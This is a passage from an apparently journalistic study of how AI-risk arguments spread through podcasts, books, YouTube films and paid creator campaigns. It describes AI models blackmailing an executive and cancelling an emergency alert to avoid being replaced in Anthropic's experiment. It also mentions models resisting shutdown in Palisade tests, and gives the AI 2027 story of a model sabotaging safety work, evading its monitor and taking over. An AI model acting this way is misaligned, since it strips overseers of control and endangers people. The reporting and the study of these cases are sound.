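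Dwarkesh Patel's podcast is narrower and assumes more knowledge. People who work on AI listen to it closely, though it isn't in either of Spotify's top tens. Patel is known for reading a guest's research beforehand and arguing about it. In April 2023, two months after the *Bankless* interview, he spent about four hours disputing Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument that AI will cause human extinction. In October 2025 the researcher Andrej Karpathy told him that AI able to do most human work was still about a decade away.

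Two smaller shows are mainly about catastrophe. Liron Shapira started one of them, *Doom Debates*, in 2024 to ask well-informed guests why their p(doom) is lower than his own, which is about 50%. In *Why I Started Doom Debates & How to Succeed in AI Risk Communications*, a talk to other creators, Shapira (2026) said he had 150,000 YouTube subscribers, according to the transcript, and about 2,000 hours of viewing per video. The viewing time is more informative than the subscriber count. It equals about 1,300 people watching a 90-minute debate to the end, or many more watching a few minutes each. He also said that 96% of his audience was male, which he wasn't happy about.

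John Sherman, a former journalist, hosts the AI Risk Network's podcast *For Humanity* for listeners with no technical background. Its Apple Podcasts page describes it as solely about the threat of human extinction, but by 2026 Sherman was also interviewing people about power equipment and electricity bills. One guest, Elena Schlossberg, had fought data centres in Virginia for 12 years and had not heard the extinction argument laid out as it was on the show. She doubted that AI would become self-aware, but she could imagine people relying on a system whose mistakes set off a disaster, which she compared to the film *WarGames* rather than *The Terminator*.

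### How researchers took the arguments apart

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to compare guests' arguments on Fridman's podcast, covering all but two of the first 493 episodes, from April 2018 to March 2026. They looked for where the reasoning of optimistic and pessimistic guests diverges, without judging who was right.

Two models, one from DeepSeek and one from Anthropic, first summarised what each guest had said about AI's effects on people and society, leaving out Fridman's side of the conversation. An older OpenAI model, GPT-4.1, compared the two summaries with the transcript and wrote a final one. The same three models then worked from that summary to list each conclusion the guest had reached and the premises supporting it, again with GPT-4.1 making the final decision. They sorted the premises into five types:

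- A factual premise is about the present or past, such as "routine office work can already be replaced with software".
- A forecast is about the future, such as "AI will make many jobs go away".
- A causal premise connects one thing to another, such as "automation widens wealth gaps".
- An evaluative premise says that something is good or bad.
- A definitional premise says what a word covers, such as "true connection means being deeply understood".

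The models also filled in premises that a guest's argument needed but the guest had not stated. About three-quarters of the conclusions depended on at least one of these unstated premises. Guests nearly always stated their facts and forecasts, but they left out 42.5% of their value judgements and 39.7% of their definitions, presumably because these seemed obvious to them.

Two doctoral students extracted the arguments from a sample of 30 summaries themselves, then checked what the models had produced from them. In the first round, in November 2025, one or both students had reservations about 11 of 109 chains of reasoning. After the researchers revised the system, both accepted 196 of 200 without reservation and found nothing invented.

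That is reassuring about one step, but the students read summaries that a model had written, so they could not have noticed if a summary misrepresented a guest. Accepting a sensible-looking chain is also easier than arriving at the same one independently. The students did not check the later stage, in which the models decided whether two guests contradicted each other and over what.

### Where optimists and pessimists part ways

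The models found 1,943 conclusions about AI's risks and effects. Of these, 209 were about existential risk (87 optimistic, 106 pessimistic, 16 neutral), 120 were about jobs (66 optimistic, 36 pessimistic), and 98 were about human relationships (36 optimistic, 29 pessimistic).

For each subject, the researchers paired every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one from a different person. They then used the models to check whether one speaker could consistently hold both. The models classified 82.0% of 9,182 pairs on existential risk as inconsistent, compared with 36.9% of pairs on jobs and 25.7% on relationships. So guests who sounded opposed on AI companions were usually talking about different things. For example, someone can believe both that a chatbot eases loneliness and that companies will build chatbots to keep people hooked.

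Where two conclusions conflicted, the models searched for the premises that clashed. A clash counted as a "root" if it did not depend on another clash. The table gives the share of roots of each type. The figure in brackets is that type's share of all the premises the guests used, which is roughly the share of roots one would expect if guests were equally likely to disagree about any premise.

| Type of premise | Existential risk | Jobs | Relationships |
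|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 40.1% (28.6%) | 37.8% (29.0%) | 42.3% (24.0%) |
| Forecast | 25.7% (10.7%) | 47.8% (18.9%) | 10.7% (12.1%) |
| Factual | 19.0% (38.6%) | 7.5% (33.8%) | 6.9% (34.2%) |
| Evaluative | 11.1% (16.6%) | 6.7% (15.8%) | 29.6% (25.6%) |
| Definitional | 4.0% (5.5%) | 0.2% (2.5%) | 10.4% (4.1%) |

Guests discussed facts most often but rarely disagreed about them. On existential risk, they disagreed about how AI works and what it will do. The most common pessimistic argument, made by 12 speakers, was that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would have no place for humans. The most common optimistic argument, made by 10, was that nobody can identify a credible path to superintelligence in the near future. Others argued that machines lack the drive to dominate because that drive evolved in animals and nobody is building it into software.

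Nearly half of the roots on jobs were forecasts. Optimists expected new work to replace the old, as it has before. Some pessimists replied that earlier machines took over physical or routine tasks and left people the work that required thinking, but AI may take over that work too.

Relationships were the only subject on which values and definitions came up more often than expected. Eugenia Kuyda, who founded the chatbot company Replika, told Fridman that 80% of conversations with it made users feel better straight away. In another episode, the neuroscientist Andrew Huberman said he preferred real human contact and disliked the thought of AI personas on dating sites. He didn't dispute any such measurement, and more data about users' moods would not settle his objection. However, there were so few conclusions about relationships that the higher frequency of values and definitions could be due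 to chance.

The finding that values matter little to the extinction debate is more secure, but unspoken values are the hardest premises to recover from a transcript, and the researchers relied on models to supply them. In support of the finding, Koçak and colleagues cite an earlier project in which opposing experts argued directly with one another for months. That project also traced the disagreement to forecasts and causes, and few of the experts changed their minds.

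Some pairs of guests also disagree about what counts as an argument. Marc Andreessen told Fridman that claims about AI killing everyone are untestable and self-contradictory, and so closer to religion than science. On the same podcast, Yudkowsky had described a specific sequence in which an AI finds security flaws, leaves its computer and improves itself unobserved. The two would have to agree on what counts as evidence before a forecast could settle their dispute.

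The dates of the interviews also complicate comparisons between guests. The investor Ray Dalio, whom the researchers contrast with Altman on jobs, spoke to Fridman in 2019, while Altman spoke to him in 2023, after ChatGPT's release. Their views may differ partly because Altman had seen developments that Dalio had not. The researchers found that the odds of a pessimistic conclusion were about 1.5 times as high after ChatGPT's release.

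### Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy

LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, appeared on episode 416 in March 2024, and Yampolskiy on episode 431 that June. They never debated on the show, so the models compared what each had said separately.

LeCun concluded that people overstate the catastrophic risks and that developers can manage them step by step. His argument has 15 premises, which fall into several lines of thought:

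1. Superintelligence will arrive gradually. Developers will first build systems as clever as a cat and add safeguards as they go.
2. Humans want to dominate because they are a social species, and nobody has much reason to build that drive into a machine. Future systems can have rules such as "obey humans" built in, which today's language models can't.
3. Engineers did not begin with a general theory of jet engine safety. They improved the engines for decades, and better engines were safer ones.
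4. Many groups will build AI at once. If one system goes rogue, good ones can be used against it, and personal assistants will block manipulative messages as a spam filter does.
5. Language models add little to what a search engine already offers someone who wants a biological weapon, and making one takes practical skill.

Yampolskiy concluded that nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligence, and compared the task to building a perpetual motion machine. Permanent control would require writing the most complex software ever and keeping it free of bugs for a century or more, while it improved and rewrote itself and dealt with malicious people. Mathematical proofs about code can approach certainty but never reach it, and a program that modifies itself could store parts of its code where no proof would cover them. A mistake that caused extinction also couldn't be corrected afterward,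 as mistakes in ordinary computer security can.

The models found seven clashes between these arguments and reduced them to three roots.

*Will AI improve slowly enough for safety work to keep up?* People can measure how capable each new model is and how long developers take to find and fix its faults. If developers keep releasing stronger systems that still have the old faults, LeCun's first point weakens. But Yampolskiy said only that systems keep improving, so slow progress would not refute him.

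Researchers can set attacking and defending AIs against each other on sealed networks as a small-scale test of whether good systems can stop a rogue one. Repeated wins for the defenders would support LeCun's view that they can, at least for attacks that people survive.

LeCun observed that people have always found countermeasures to new technologies. Yampolskiy replies that this record includes only mistakes people could recover from. History cannot settle the disagreement directly, because if humanity had failed to recover from a mistake, nobody would be here to record it.

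The second and third roots both depend on Yampolskiy's premise that there is no second chance, so there are two disputes, one about speed and one about recovery.

On *For Humanity*, Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research discussed the group's experiments in which language models sometimes prevented their own shutdown despite instructions to allow it. The results support Yampolskiy's worry about today's systems but don't settle his disagreement with LeCun, who had already said that language models are not controllable in the way he wants and was defending a different design. The same result in a system built to that design would be strong evidence against LeCun's view.

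LeCun's claim about biological weapons now looks weaker. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model would give real help to someone with basic technical training. This doesn't prove that it would, but LeCun had stated the opposite as fact.

The two conclusions may also be less opposed than the models' output indicated. No engineer can guarantee that a jet engine will never fail, yet airlines manage the risk. Someone could agree with Yampolskiy that a guarantee is impossible and with LeCun that the danger is manageable. The total risk then depends on how the yearly risk changes. If the chance of an unrecoverable failure stays at 1% a year, humanity has about a 37% chance of getting through a century. If it starts at 1% and halves every year, the total never exceeds 2%. LeCun's comparison to jet engines suggests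 the second pattern, but Yampolskiy thinks software that rewrites itself won't follow it.

### Depth and scrutiny

The LeCun episode is good evidence of the value of long interviews. A headline has room to say that he dismisses the danger, but usually not that he doubts current language models can be controlled and is counting on a different kind of AI. His optimism therefore offers little comfort about the products companies sell now.

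Bhaskar Sunkara, who founded the magazine *Jacobin* and has been a guest of Fridman's, made a similar case to CJR. He thought open-ended conversations could teach listeners a lot about people's worldviews and were as valuable as hostile interviews. But a long interview doesn't guarantee candor. Daniel Roher, who interviewed Altman for a documentary about AI, told Sherman that he had found "no interior life" in AI chief executives, only polished talking points.

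Critics of the format fault hosts first for the questions they don't ask. Siobhan McHugh, who studies podcasts at the University of Wollongong in Australia, called the result "glorified PR". CJR lists several examples from Fridman's political interviews. When Robert F. Kennedy Jr. said that the CIA was the world's biggest funder of journalism, Fridman nodded along. When Donald Trump called Kamala Harris a communist and then a Marxist, Fridman objected that her father was the Marxist, which was also wrong. These cases aren't about AI, and Fridman knows far more about computing than about the CIA, but they show that an error can reach millions of people when only the host is in a position to catch it.

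In December 2024 the BBC examined 15 health episodes of Bartlett's show and counted an average of 14 harmful claims per episode that went against extensive scientific evidence. Bartlett's production company said the show offered guests freedom of expression. Nobody seems to have done a similar count for its AI episodes, which would be harder because so many of the claims are forecasts.

Guest selection may shape what listeners hear more than soft questions do. Fridman's audience grew from thousands to millions after Elon Musk gave him an interview in 2019, according to CJR. Musk had noticed a disputed MIT study, led by Fridman, which claimed that drivers using Tesla's Autopilot did not become distracted. Zuckerberg, Altman and Andreessen came on later. Koçak and colleagues found that guests from industry were less likely than academics to reach pessimistic conclusions about AI, so a host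 who books more executives will tend to produce a more hopeful show, even if he expresses no optimism himself. For the same reason, the count of 106 pessimistic conclusions to 87 optimistic ones reflects Fridman's choice of guests and can't be treated as a poll of experts.

Shapira's remedy is to argue with everyone. He told fellow creators that he wanted a world where nobody could "just go on a podcast and spout their PR", and estimated that his show was about 1% of the way to where it needed to be. The past guests he named include the Nobel laureate Michael Levitt, the economics writer Noah Smith, and well-known AI safety figures such as Yudkowsky and Max Tegmark. None of them heads a leading AI company, and the executives who do have little reason to appear on his show while gentler hosts with much larger audiences keep inviting them.

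## 2025 to early 2026: an online scenario, a book and videos seen by millions

In April 2025 five writers published *AI 2027*, a website that follows an imaginary company almost month by month, from clumsy office assistants in mid-2025 to a superintelligence at the end of 2027. A book and several very popular videos came out over the next year. Many of the people they reached encountered the argument that AI could cause human extinction as a story with characters and an ending.

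### The story in *AI 2027*

The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, left OpenAI in 2024 because he thought it was acting recklessly, according to The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025). In 2021 he had written a shorter scenario that correctly anticipated $100 million training runs and American limits on chip exports. He wrote the new one with Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and Eli Lifland, who ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of a RAND forecasting contest. Scott Alexander, who presented the team in *Introducing AI 2027* on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, volunteered to rewrite their text to make it enjoyable to read.

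In the story, an American company called OpenBrain trains its models mainly to do AI research. By early 2026, they help it progress 50% faster than it would without them. Later that year, AI disrupts the job market for junior programmers, and 10,000 people protest in Washington. In February 2027, China steals the company's newest model, Agent-2, and the American and Chinese governments start to act as if they are in an arms race. By March, OpenBrain is running 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which does any coding job better than the best engineers. Agent-3 no longer reasons in English that the staff can read.

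The alignment failure comes in September with Agent-4. Its training rewarded honesty as well as success at hard tasks, but on most questions nobody could tell honest answers from ones that only looked honest. Agent-4 ends up with drives to continue its research and gain influence, and it treats the company's rules as an annoyance. Agent-3, which monitors Agent-4, finds signs that it is sabotaging safety work. A whistleblower tells *The New York Times*, and a committee of officials and executives has to decide whether to stop using Agent-4 when the evidence is circumstantial and the Chinese are two months behind.

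Readers then choose an ending. In the "race" version, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 builds a successor loyal to itself. That successor becomes the favourite adviser of senior officials and, in 2030, kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. In the "slowdown" version, the committee stops, researchers build a system they can understand, and humanity survives under a small group of people with enormous power. The authors do not recommend either ending as a plan.

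The trouble in this story comes from training that nobody can check and from a rival close behind, rather than from someone giving a machine a foolish instruction, as happens in the popular version of the paperclip example. Readers who doubt the part about biological weapons can still find the committee meeting believable.

### The forecast and its critics

The story depends on AI being able to do all of OpenBrain's coding by March 2027. The forecast behind that date starts from measurements by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR times skilled people on programming tasks and estimates the length of the longest tasks a model can usually complete. That length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and about every four months after that. According to the forecast, if the doubling kept getting faster, by March 2027 models could succeed four times out of five at work that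 takes a person years. The forecast allows extra time for the difference between METR's tasks and real work, and uses simulations to produce a range of dates.

For each later step, they estimated how long people alone would need and divided that time by how much AI would speed up the research. A step that would take people five years would take about ten weeks if research ran 25 times as fast.

*A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, by the pseudonymous computational physicist titotal (2025), was the most detailed criticism. Its main target was the accelerating curve, a version of the model in which each doubling of task length takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes four months, all the doublings together fit into 40 months, however many there are, so the curve reaches tasks of infinite length on a fixed date.

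On such a curve, today's abilities have little effect on the forecast. An AI that starts with one-hour tasks reaches tasks that take a working year (2,000 hours) in about 27 months, and one that starts with one-minute tasks takes about 33. With a constant four-month doubling time, they would take 44 and 67 months. The forecast therefore depends mainly on the shape of the curve. METR's figures gave some reason to expect acceleration, but not this particular curve, and the model included no range of uncertainty for it.

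In *AI 2027 misrepresents scientific reports*, Davies separately complained that the reports the scenario cites don't support its predictions. This complaint matters less, because the scenario's writers could replace a weak citation and keep the forecast.

Lifland checked titotal's critique for errors before it was published. The AI 2027 authors had updated their model that month, though titotal thought most of the objections still applied. They defended publishing a flawed model by saying that others could see the reasoning and improve it. *The practical value of flawed models* argued similarly, although its author had set the chance of the accelerating curve to roughly zero when trying out the code. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* argued that titotal demanded too close a match with past data, and its author would have left the word "bad" out of the critique's title.

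In July 2025 the authors pushed back their median date for an AI that can do all coding by a year and a half. That December they corrected a graph on the site because their model had not produced the original curve.

Many readers had also misunderstood the prediction. The authors considered 2027 the most likely single year, but their medians, the dates by which they saw a 50% chance, were later. Lifland's median for full coding ability was 2030. Someone who gives 2027 a 20% chance and every other year less can call 2027 the best guess and still expect to be wrong. In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said the story's dates had roughly matched Kokotajlo's median when they started writing. He also said they had accepted a less likely story to make it more detailed.

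Kokotajlo and his co-authors added a note about this to the site only on 22 November 2025, more than seven months after publication. They had contributed to the confusion by naming the project after a year. That month Kokotajlo wrote on X that his estimate was now "around 2030", with a lot of uncertainty. The original date, March 2027, is still ahead, so nobody can yet say it was wrong.

### How the scenario reached politicians

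Kokotajlo and Alexander discussed the scenario on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast on the day it came out. Twelve days later, *Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland on Their AI 2027 Report* (Frazier, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2025) explained it to an audience interested in national security law. In May, Ross Douthat interviewed Kokotajlo for a *New York Times* podcast.

Later that month Vice President J. D. Vance told Douthat that he had read the paper, though he hadn't listened to the interview. Douthat asked whether the United States could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. The committee in the story carries on for much the same reason. Vance's answer gives no sign that the scenario changed his mind, but it had reached the White House in under two months, with help from an established outlet.

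### The book and its reviewers

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, came out on 16 September 2025. The book makes an argument close to the one *Bankless* listeners heard in 2023: nobody can choose what a superintelligence will want, and there will be no second try. Yudkowsky and Soares call for an international ban on building superintelligence.

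Soares had announced the book on LessWrong in May and asked readers to order it early, since advance orders count towards first-week sales. It reached the *New York Times* bestseller list. Its place there partly reflects how well the authors had organised people who already agreed with them, so it is a poor guide to how many readers they persuaded.

Podcasts and video channels gave both authors a lot of airtime. Sam Harris interviewed them for his podcast *Making Sense*, and Soares talked for five hours with the presenter of the YouTube channel AI in Context. An interview is weak evidence that the host agrees with the guest. Hank Green, a popular science presenter, also interviewed Soares, but The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* quotes Green as saying he leans towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us".

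Newspaper and magazine reviewers were harsher on the whole. Stephen Marche compared the book to a Scientology manual in *The New York Times*. Jacob Aron of *New Scientist* found the argument readable but fatally flawed, and Adam Becker, in *The Atlantic*, thought such warnings helped the companies they were aimed at. David Shariatmadari was more sympathetic in *The Guardian*, calling the case clear and its conclusions hard to accept.

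On forums and blogs, people who already feared AI debated the book's reasoning. Alexander agreed with much of it but disliked the middle section, a story about an escaped AI called Sable, because the plot depends on a sudden technical leap. William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found effective altruism, was disappointed by the book. He thought it relied too heavily on the comparison with evolution, assumed that AI would jump suddenly from weak to overwhelmingly powerful, and treated imperfect alignment as if it meant certain catastrophe.

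MacAskill's objections are more useful than Marche's comparison because each identifies a specific premise to doubt. The comparison may be a fair description of the book's tone, but Yudkowsky could accept it without changing the book's argument.

*The New York Times* also published a profile of Yudkowsky, and Ezra Klein interviewed him at length for one of its podcasts. Format partly explains the difference in reception, because reviewers are expected to reach a verdict within a page, while interviewers can discuss the argument for an hour or more without giving one.

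The book also came up after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home in 2026. Chris Lehane of OpenAI blamed the rhetoric of "doomers", and a Substack account in the alleged attacker's name had posted about the book, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. Such a post is weak evidence of what caused the attack.

### AI in Context, Species and *The AI Doc*

80,000 Hours, a careers charity in the effective altruism movement, started the video channel AI in Context in 2025. In its first long film, *We're Not Ready for Superintelligence*, the presenter Aric Floyd, a former actor, retells *AI 2027*. Messinger (2025) wrote in *Retrospective and Learnings from AI in Context's First Two Videos* that the team had expected 15,000 to 50,000 views. By December 2025 the film had 8.9 million.

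Those views add up to 1.4 million hours, an average of about nine minutes each, or 29% of the film. No more than about three in ten views can therefore have reached the end of the story. An email to the charity's 500,000 newsletter subscribers helped at the start. The subject helped too, since a BBC World Service video on *AI 2027* also did unusually well, and one by the physics YouTuber Mithuna Yoganathan drew about eight times her usual audience.

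Some commenters called the film speculative or alarmist, and others doubted its premise that language models could become superintelligent. Matt Reardon, a member of the effective altruism community, complained that it didn't make an argument. A film that shows one course of events can frighten viewers without making clear which assumption to question.

*MechaHitler*, the second film on 80,000 Hours' channel, avoids some of that problem because it covers a real event. For 16 hours in July 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler. The film drew fewer viewers than the first, but they watched a larger share of it (35%). Commenters disagreed about whether it was too soft or too hard on Musk.

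Drew Spartz runs Species, which had more than 300,000 subscribers by April 2026. Besides the blackmail video, he made one on *AI 2027* that got several million views, according to *What’s going on in video in AI Safety these days* (2025). He has since moved from industry news towards stories about how AI could take over. He told an audience of creators that stories evoke "the most primal caveman emotion".

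| Video | Views | Date | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species, on the blackmail experiment | 10 million | April 2026 | Spartz, in The Philadelphia Inquirer |
| AI in Context, *We're Not Ready for Superintelligence* | 8.9 million | December 2025 | Messinger |
| Trailer for *The AI Doc* | 5.8 million | April 2026 | The Philadelphia Inquirer |
| AI in Context, on Grok | 2.7 million | December 2025 | Messinger |

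AI safety groups paid for some of the other popular videos of the period. Enthusiasts can also read too much into view counts. One forum member suggested that a French video with nearly five million views had plausibly reached more than 10% of French adults. France has over 50 million adults, so the share would be below 10% even if every view came from a different adult. Messinger was more careful, admitting that the AI in Context team had no good data on who was watching or whether they did anything differently afterwards.

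*The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist* opened at the Sundance festival in January 2026 and in cinemas that March. Its co-director Daniel Roher, who was about to become a father, asks people who expect catastrophe and people who expect a golden age what sort of world his child will live in. He also interviews critics of both and the heads of leading AI companies. The trailer, which prominently features Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research, has 5.8 million views. Studios often pay to show trailers as advertisements, which can add to the count, and many people who watch a trailer never see the film. The film was released by Focus Features, a Hollywood distributor, and was a less independent production than the YouTube films.

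### One experiment, told three ways

In June 2025 Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, an experiment that newspapers and video makers covered heavily. It gave 16 models from several companies the role of "Alex", an AI that reads and sends email at a fictional firm. Alex had instructions to serve American interests. The emails showed that the firm was turning towards a global outlook, and that an executive, Kyle Johnson, would wipe Alex at 5 p.m. and install a replacement with opposite aims. They also showed that Johnson was having an affair.

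Each model went through this 100 times. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash attempted blackmail in 96% of runs and GPT-4.1 in 80%. Four of the 16 models did so in 15% of runs or fewer, including Llama 4 Maverick, which never did.

The researchers had repeatedly rewritten the prompts to make two Claude models misbehave more often. They also added hints that colleagues had already failed to change Johnson's mind and that the rest of the board was out of reach, so that blackmail looked like the only way to stop the wipe. When they removed both the threat and the conflict of aims, no model blackmailed anyone.

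In another test, which Anthropic called "extremely contrived", Johnson was trapped in a server room without enough oxygen, and the model could cancel the alert to emergency services. Seven of the ten models in the published results cancelled it more than half the time.

These results show what models may do when ethical options seem unavailable, but they can't establish how often a model would blackmail a real employer. Anthropic knew of no real case. The setup may also have made the affair so prominent that it seemed meant to be used.

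The BBC's *AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed* had covered an earlier version of the test that May. It explained that the model could choose only between blackmail and accepting its replacement, and that with more options it strongly preferred ethical ones, such as pleading with managers. Nolan's (2025) *Fortune* article on the June results, *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate*, said that Anthropic had limited the models' choices and quoted its description of the fatal test as contrived. The article's one clear mistake was to give DeepSeek-R1's 79% as the lowest rate. That was the lowest among the five models in Anthropic's opening chart, but several models outside the chart scored far lower.

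The Species video opens with the claim that an AI "literally tried to murder a company employee". Playing in the World Game's *AI’s go rogue in the service of self-preservation* (2025) reproduces the transcript, in which the narrator does call the events an experiment and a "scenario", but also says that the researchers "didn't even hint" at blackmail and that the prompts were "totally neutral". The researchers never told a model to blackmail anyone, but they did hint at it, and the prompts were not neutral. This is the video's worst error, because the narrator raises the question of whether the researchers nudged the models and then answers it wrongly.

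| Finding or condition | Anthropic | *Fortune* | Species |
|---|---|---|---|
| The researchers closed off other options | Yes | Yes | Denied it |
| Some models rarely or never blackmailed | Yes | No | No |
| No blackmail without a threat or conflict of aims | Yes | No | No |
| Forbidding it cut Opus 4's rate from 96% to 37% | Yes | No | Yes |
| Opus 4 blackmailed more when it stated that the situation was real (55% against 6.5%) | Yes | No | Yes |
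| The fatal test was highly artificial | Yes | Yes | No |

The video gave two important results that *Fortune* left out, and explained at length how training can reward cheating. *Fortune* readers would still have come away with a more accurate idea of what happened, because the condition the video omitted changes the meaning of every percentage.

Spartz told the creators' gathering that the video flopped until he replaced "blackmail" with "murder" in the title, and that it then got 10 million views. The video's reference list still uses an earlier title, *Sources for No, Seriously, an AI Blackmailed a Researcher To Avoid Shutdown*. Nobody can tell how many of the views came from the new word, since YouTube may have begun recommending the video for other reasons. Messinger also found testing titles crucial, but thought dramatic wording didn't necessarily do better.

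No one was killed, though the word "murder" suggests otherwise. Spartz was not the only one to choose the more frightening half of the research. FOX 5 NY's headline, *AI willing to let humans die, blackmail to avoid shutdown, report finds*, put the deaths first, and the video's references include a *Newsweek* article about AI killing people to avoid shutdown. Even Salib (2025), writing for the legal site Lawfare, stated that essentially every model tested was willing to attempt "even murder", but Claude Sonnet 3.7 had a rate of about zero, and Anthropic published results on that test for only ten of the 16 models.

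The claim changed again when other people reacted to the video. In Asmongold TV's *AI just tried to kill someone to avoid shutdown*, a streamer known for video games plays it for his audience and jokes that the AI thinks exactly as he does. He says every major model wants to keep existing, and wonders whether AI is closer to sentience than people imagine. Anthropic had written that it couldn't tell how much of the behaviour came from a desire for self-preservation and how much from bad reasoning or suspicion of the setup.

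## 2025 to 2026: who pays creators, and how the funders measure results

ControlAI, a British AI safety nonprofit, got just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026 across all the videos on its own YouTube channel. One video it paid another channel to make got 1.6 million views, and an episode of Hank Green's *SciShow* that it sponsored got 1.8 million, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported in April 2026.

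Drew Spartz, who runs the channel Species, estimated that a creator earns roughly $30,000 to $70,000 for a sponsored long video with a million views. He gave the figure in a comment on Abramovitch and Chen's *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"* (2025), a study of such videos' cost-effectiveness. At that rate, ControlAI's two successes would have cost $100,000 to $240,000 in total.

### Programmes run by AI safety groups

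For about ten years, rich donors who feared an AI catastrophe had mostly funded research and efforts to persuade elite institutions. Andrea Miotti, who founded ControlAI, told the Inquirer that the public still had a "massive awareness gap" and that creators were a big part of how people now got information.

The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 open letter, started a digital media accelerator in 2025. By April 2026 it had funded 30 projects, and its application form listed a planned budget of $100,000 a month.

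The Frame Fellowship recruits experienced creators and teaches them about AI. About a dozen took part in the eight-week programme that ended in Berkeley in spring 2026, including former climate activists and a creator who had switched from BookTok, TikTok's community of readers. During the programme, 60% of what they published had to concern AI's effects on society. Videos about software replacing office clerks counted as much as videos about extinction, so fellows could reach their own conclusions. The rule still greatly changed what their followers saw, and someone who had followed a creator for romance novels would mostly have seen posts about AI.

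One fellow, Janet Oganah, posts on TikTok as JatGPT, mainly about AI and work. About 70% of her audience are women, and many of her viewers are in East Africa or the African diaspora. The audience of Liron Shapira's *Doom Debates* is nearly all male, so a funder who wants to reach new people has good reason to pay someone like Oganah.

Some grants are much older and larger. Rational Animations, a YouTube channel that makes animated films about AI risk and related subjects, told Abramovitch that it had received $4,395,132 in grants. At least $2.785 million came from Open Philanthropy, the funder backed by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and now called Coefficient Giving. Another $400,000 came from the charitable fund of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022.

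### What AI companies pay for

Google and Microsoft have paid some creators $400,000 to $600,000 each for campaigns lasting several months, according to CNBC reporting cited in *Google and Microsoft Are Willing to Pay Content Creators Up to $600,000* (Shibu, 2026). Other AI brands pay up to $100,000 for a single post. The Future of Life Institute's planned one-year budget of $1.2 million would cover two or three of the Google or Microsoft deals.

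Most creators earn far less. Megan Lieu, a data scientist with about 400,000 followers, has promoted Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code and usually earns $5,000 to $30,000 per campaign, according to a CNBC story that the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC reposted.

These videos usually show someone using a product. Fortune (2025) described how Brandon Edelman, who has 1.7 million followers, filmed himself asking Microsoft's Copilot about dating, imposter syndrome and whether he would still owe his credit card bills if he died. A viewer who sees a likeable person take a chatbot's advice may come to trust chatbots more, even though the video contains no argument about AI risk. Paid promotion could be one reason that the study of AI and health found the most enthusiasm on TikTok and YouTube.

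Promotion can also draw criticism. In August 2026 OpenAI took about 30 creators to Wildflower Farms, a resort in New York's Hudson Valley where rooms can cost more than $2,000 a night. The guests had lessons on OpenAI's tools and a session with a beekeeper. Coleman (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s summer camp for influencers backfires* that critics asked why a company linked to data centres that use so much energy and water was entertaining influencers in the countryside.

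Critics of the trip reached more people than its guests did, at least at first. Two videos attacking the trip had more than 500,000 views between them, while one guest's video had fewer than 15,000 views and another's had fewer than 300 likes. These figures come from 字母榜's *AI公司请达人说好话，得加钱了* (2026), a Chinese column whose title roughly means "AI companies must now pay creators extra for praise". One agent quoted in the column might charge a rich AI company 20% to 30% more than a creator's usual fee, to cover the risk of losing followers. Some creators won't accept at any price. Jack Lepiarz, who has more than 7 million followers, turned down $20,000 to promote an image generator because he thought AI would make it harder for ordinary people to earn a living.

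OpenAI told Business Insider that the trip was educational and part of a wider plan to have creators show practical uses of its products. It did not answer when asked whether it had paid the guests, covered their travel or required them to post, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI为网红举办奢华夏令营被批* (2026), a Chinese summary of the story.

### Build American AI and its backers

Other industry money promotes the industry's preferred legislation. Leading the Future is a super PAC, an American political committee that may spend unlimited amounts on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. In October 2025 it set up an offshoot, Build American AI, to advertise the industry's legislative agenda, mainly federal rather than state regulation, according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025). Unlike a super PAC, a nonprofit such as Build American AI generally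 doesn't have to name its donors.

In April 2026 a marketing agency called SM4 began offering lifestyle influencers $5,000 per video to talk about China and AI. Taylor Lorenz broke the story in WIRED, and the newsletter article *The Influence Machine* gives the main details. Build American AI supplied the brief, which included sample scripts about China taking American jobs. One script ended with "In the AI innovation race, I'm Team USA!!!" The agency wanted creators with left-of-centre audiences, especially women who post about family and lifestyle, and those audiences would not have learned who had paid for the videos.

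IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat* reports that the talking points also covered data privacy and national security. The scripts frame AI as a race against China. A viewer who accepts that framing is more likely to see new safety rules as a handicap, even if the video never mentions regulation.

In November 2026 Model Republic published a larger investigation by Philip Dowdell, *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* Dowdell found that more than 80 influencers on X had probably been paid over the previous year to promote articles that mostly favoured the industry. His evidence was the influencers' links, which usually sent readers through an intermediate address that recorded the creator and campaign before opening the article. Dowdell traced that address to Urban Legend, a marketing firm that pays creators for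 each click, sign-up or donation.

This is good evidence that Urban Legend ran the campaigns, but weaker evidence about its clients. Only one post was labelled as an advertisement and mentioned Build American AI. The firm declined to comment. Model Republic belongs to the Midas Project, a watchdog for AI companies, so it had a reason to look for this story.

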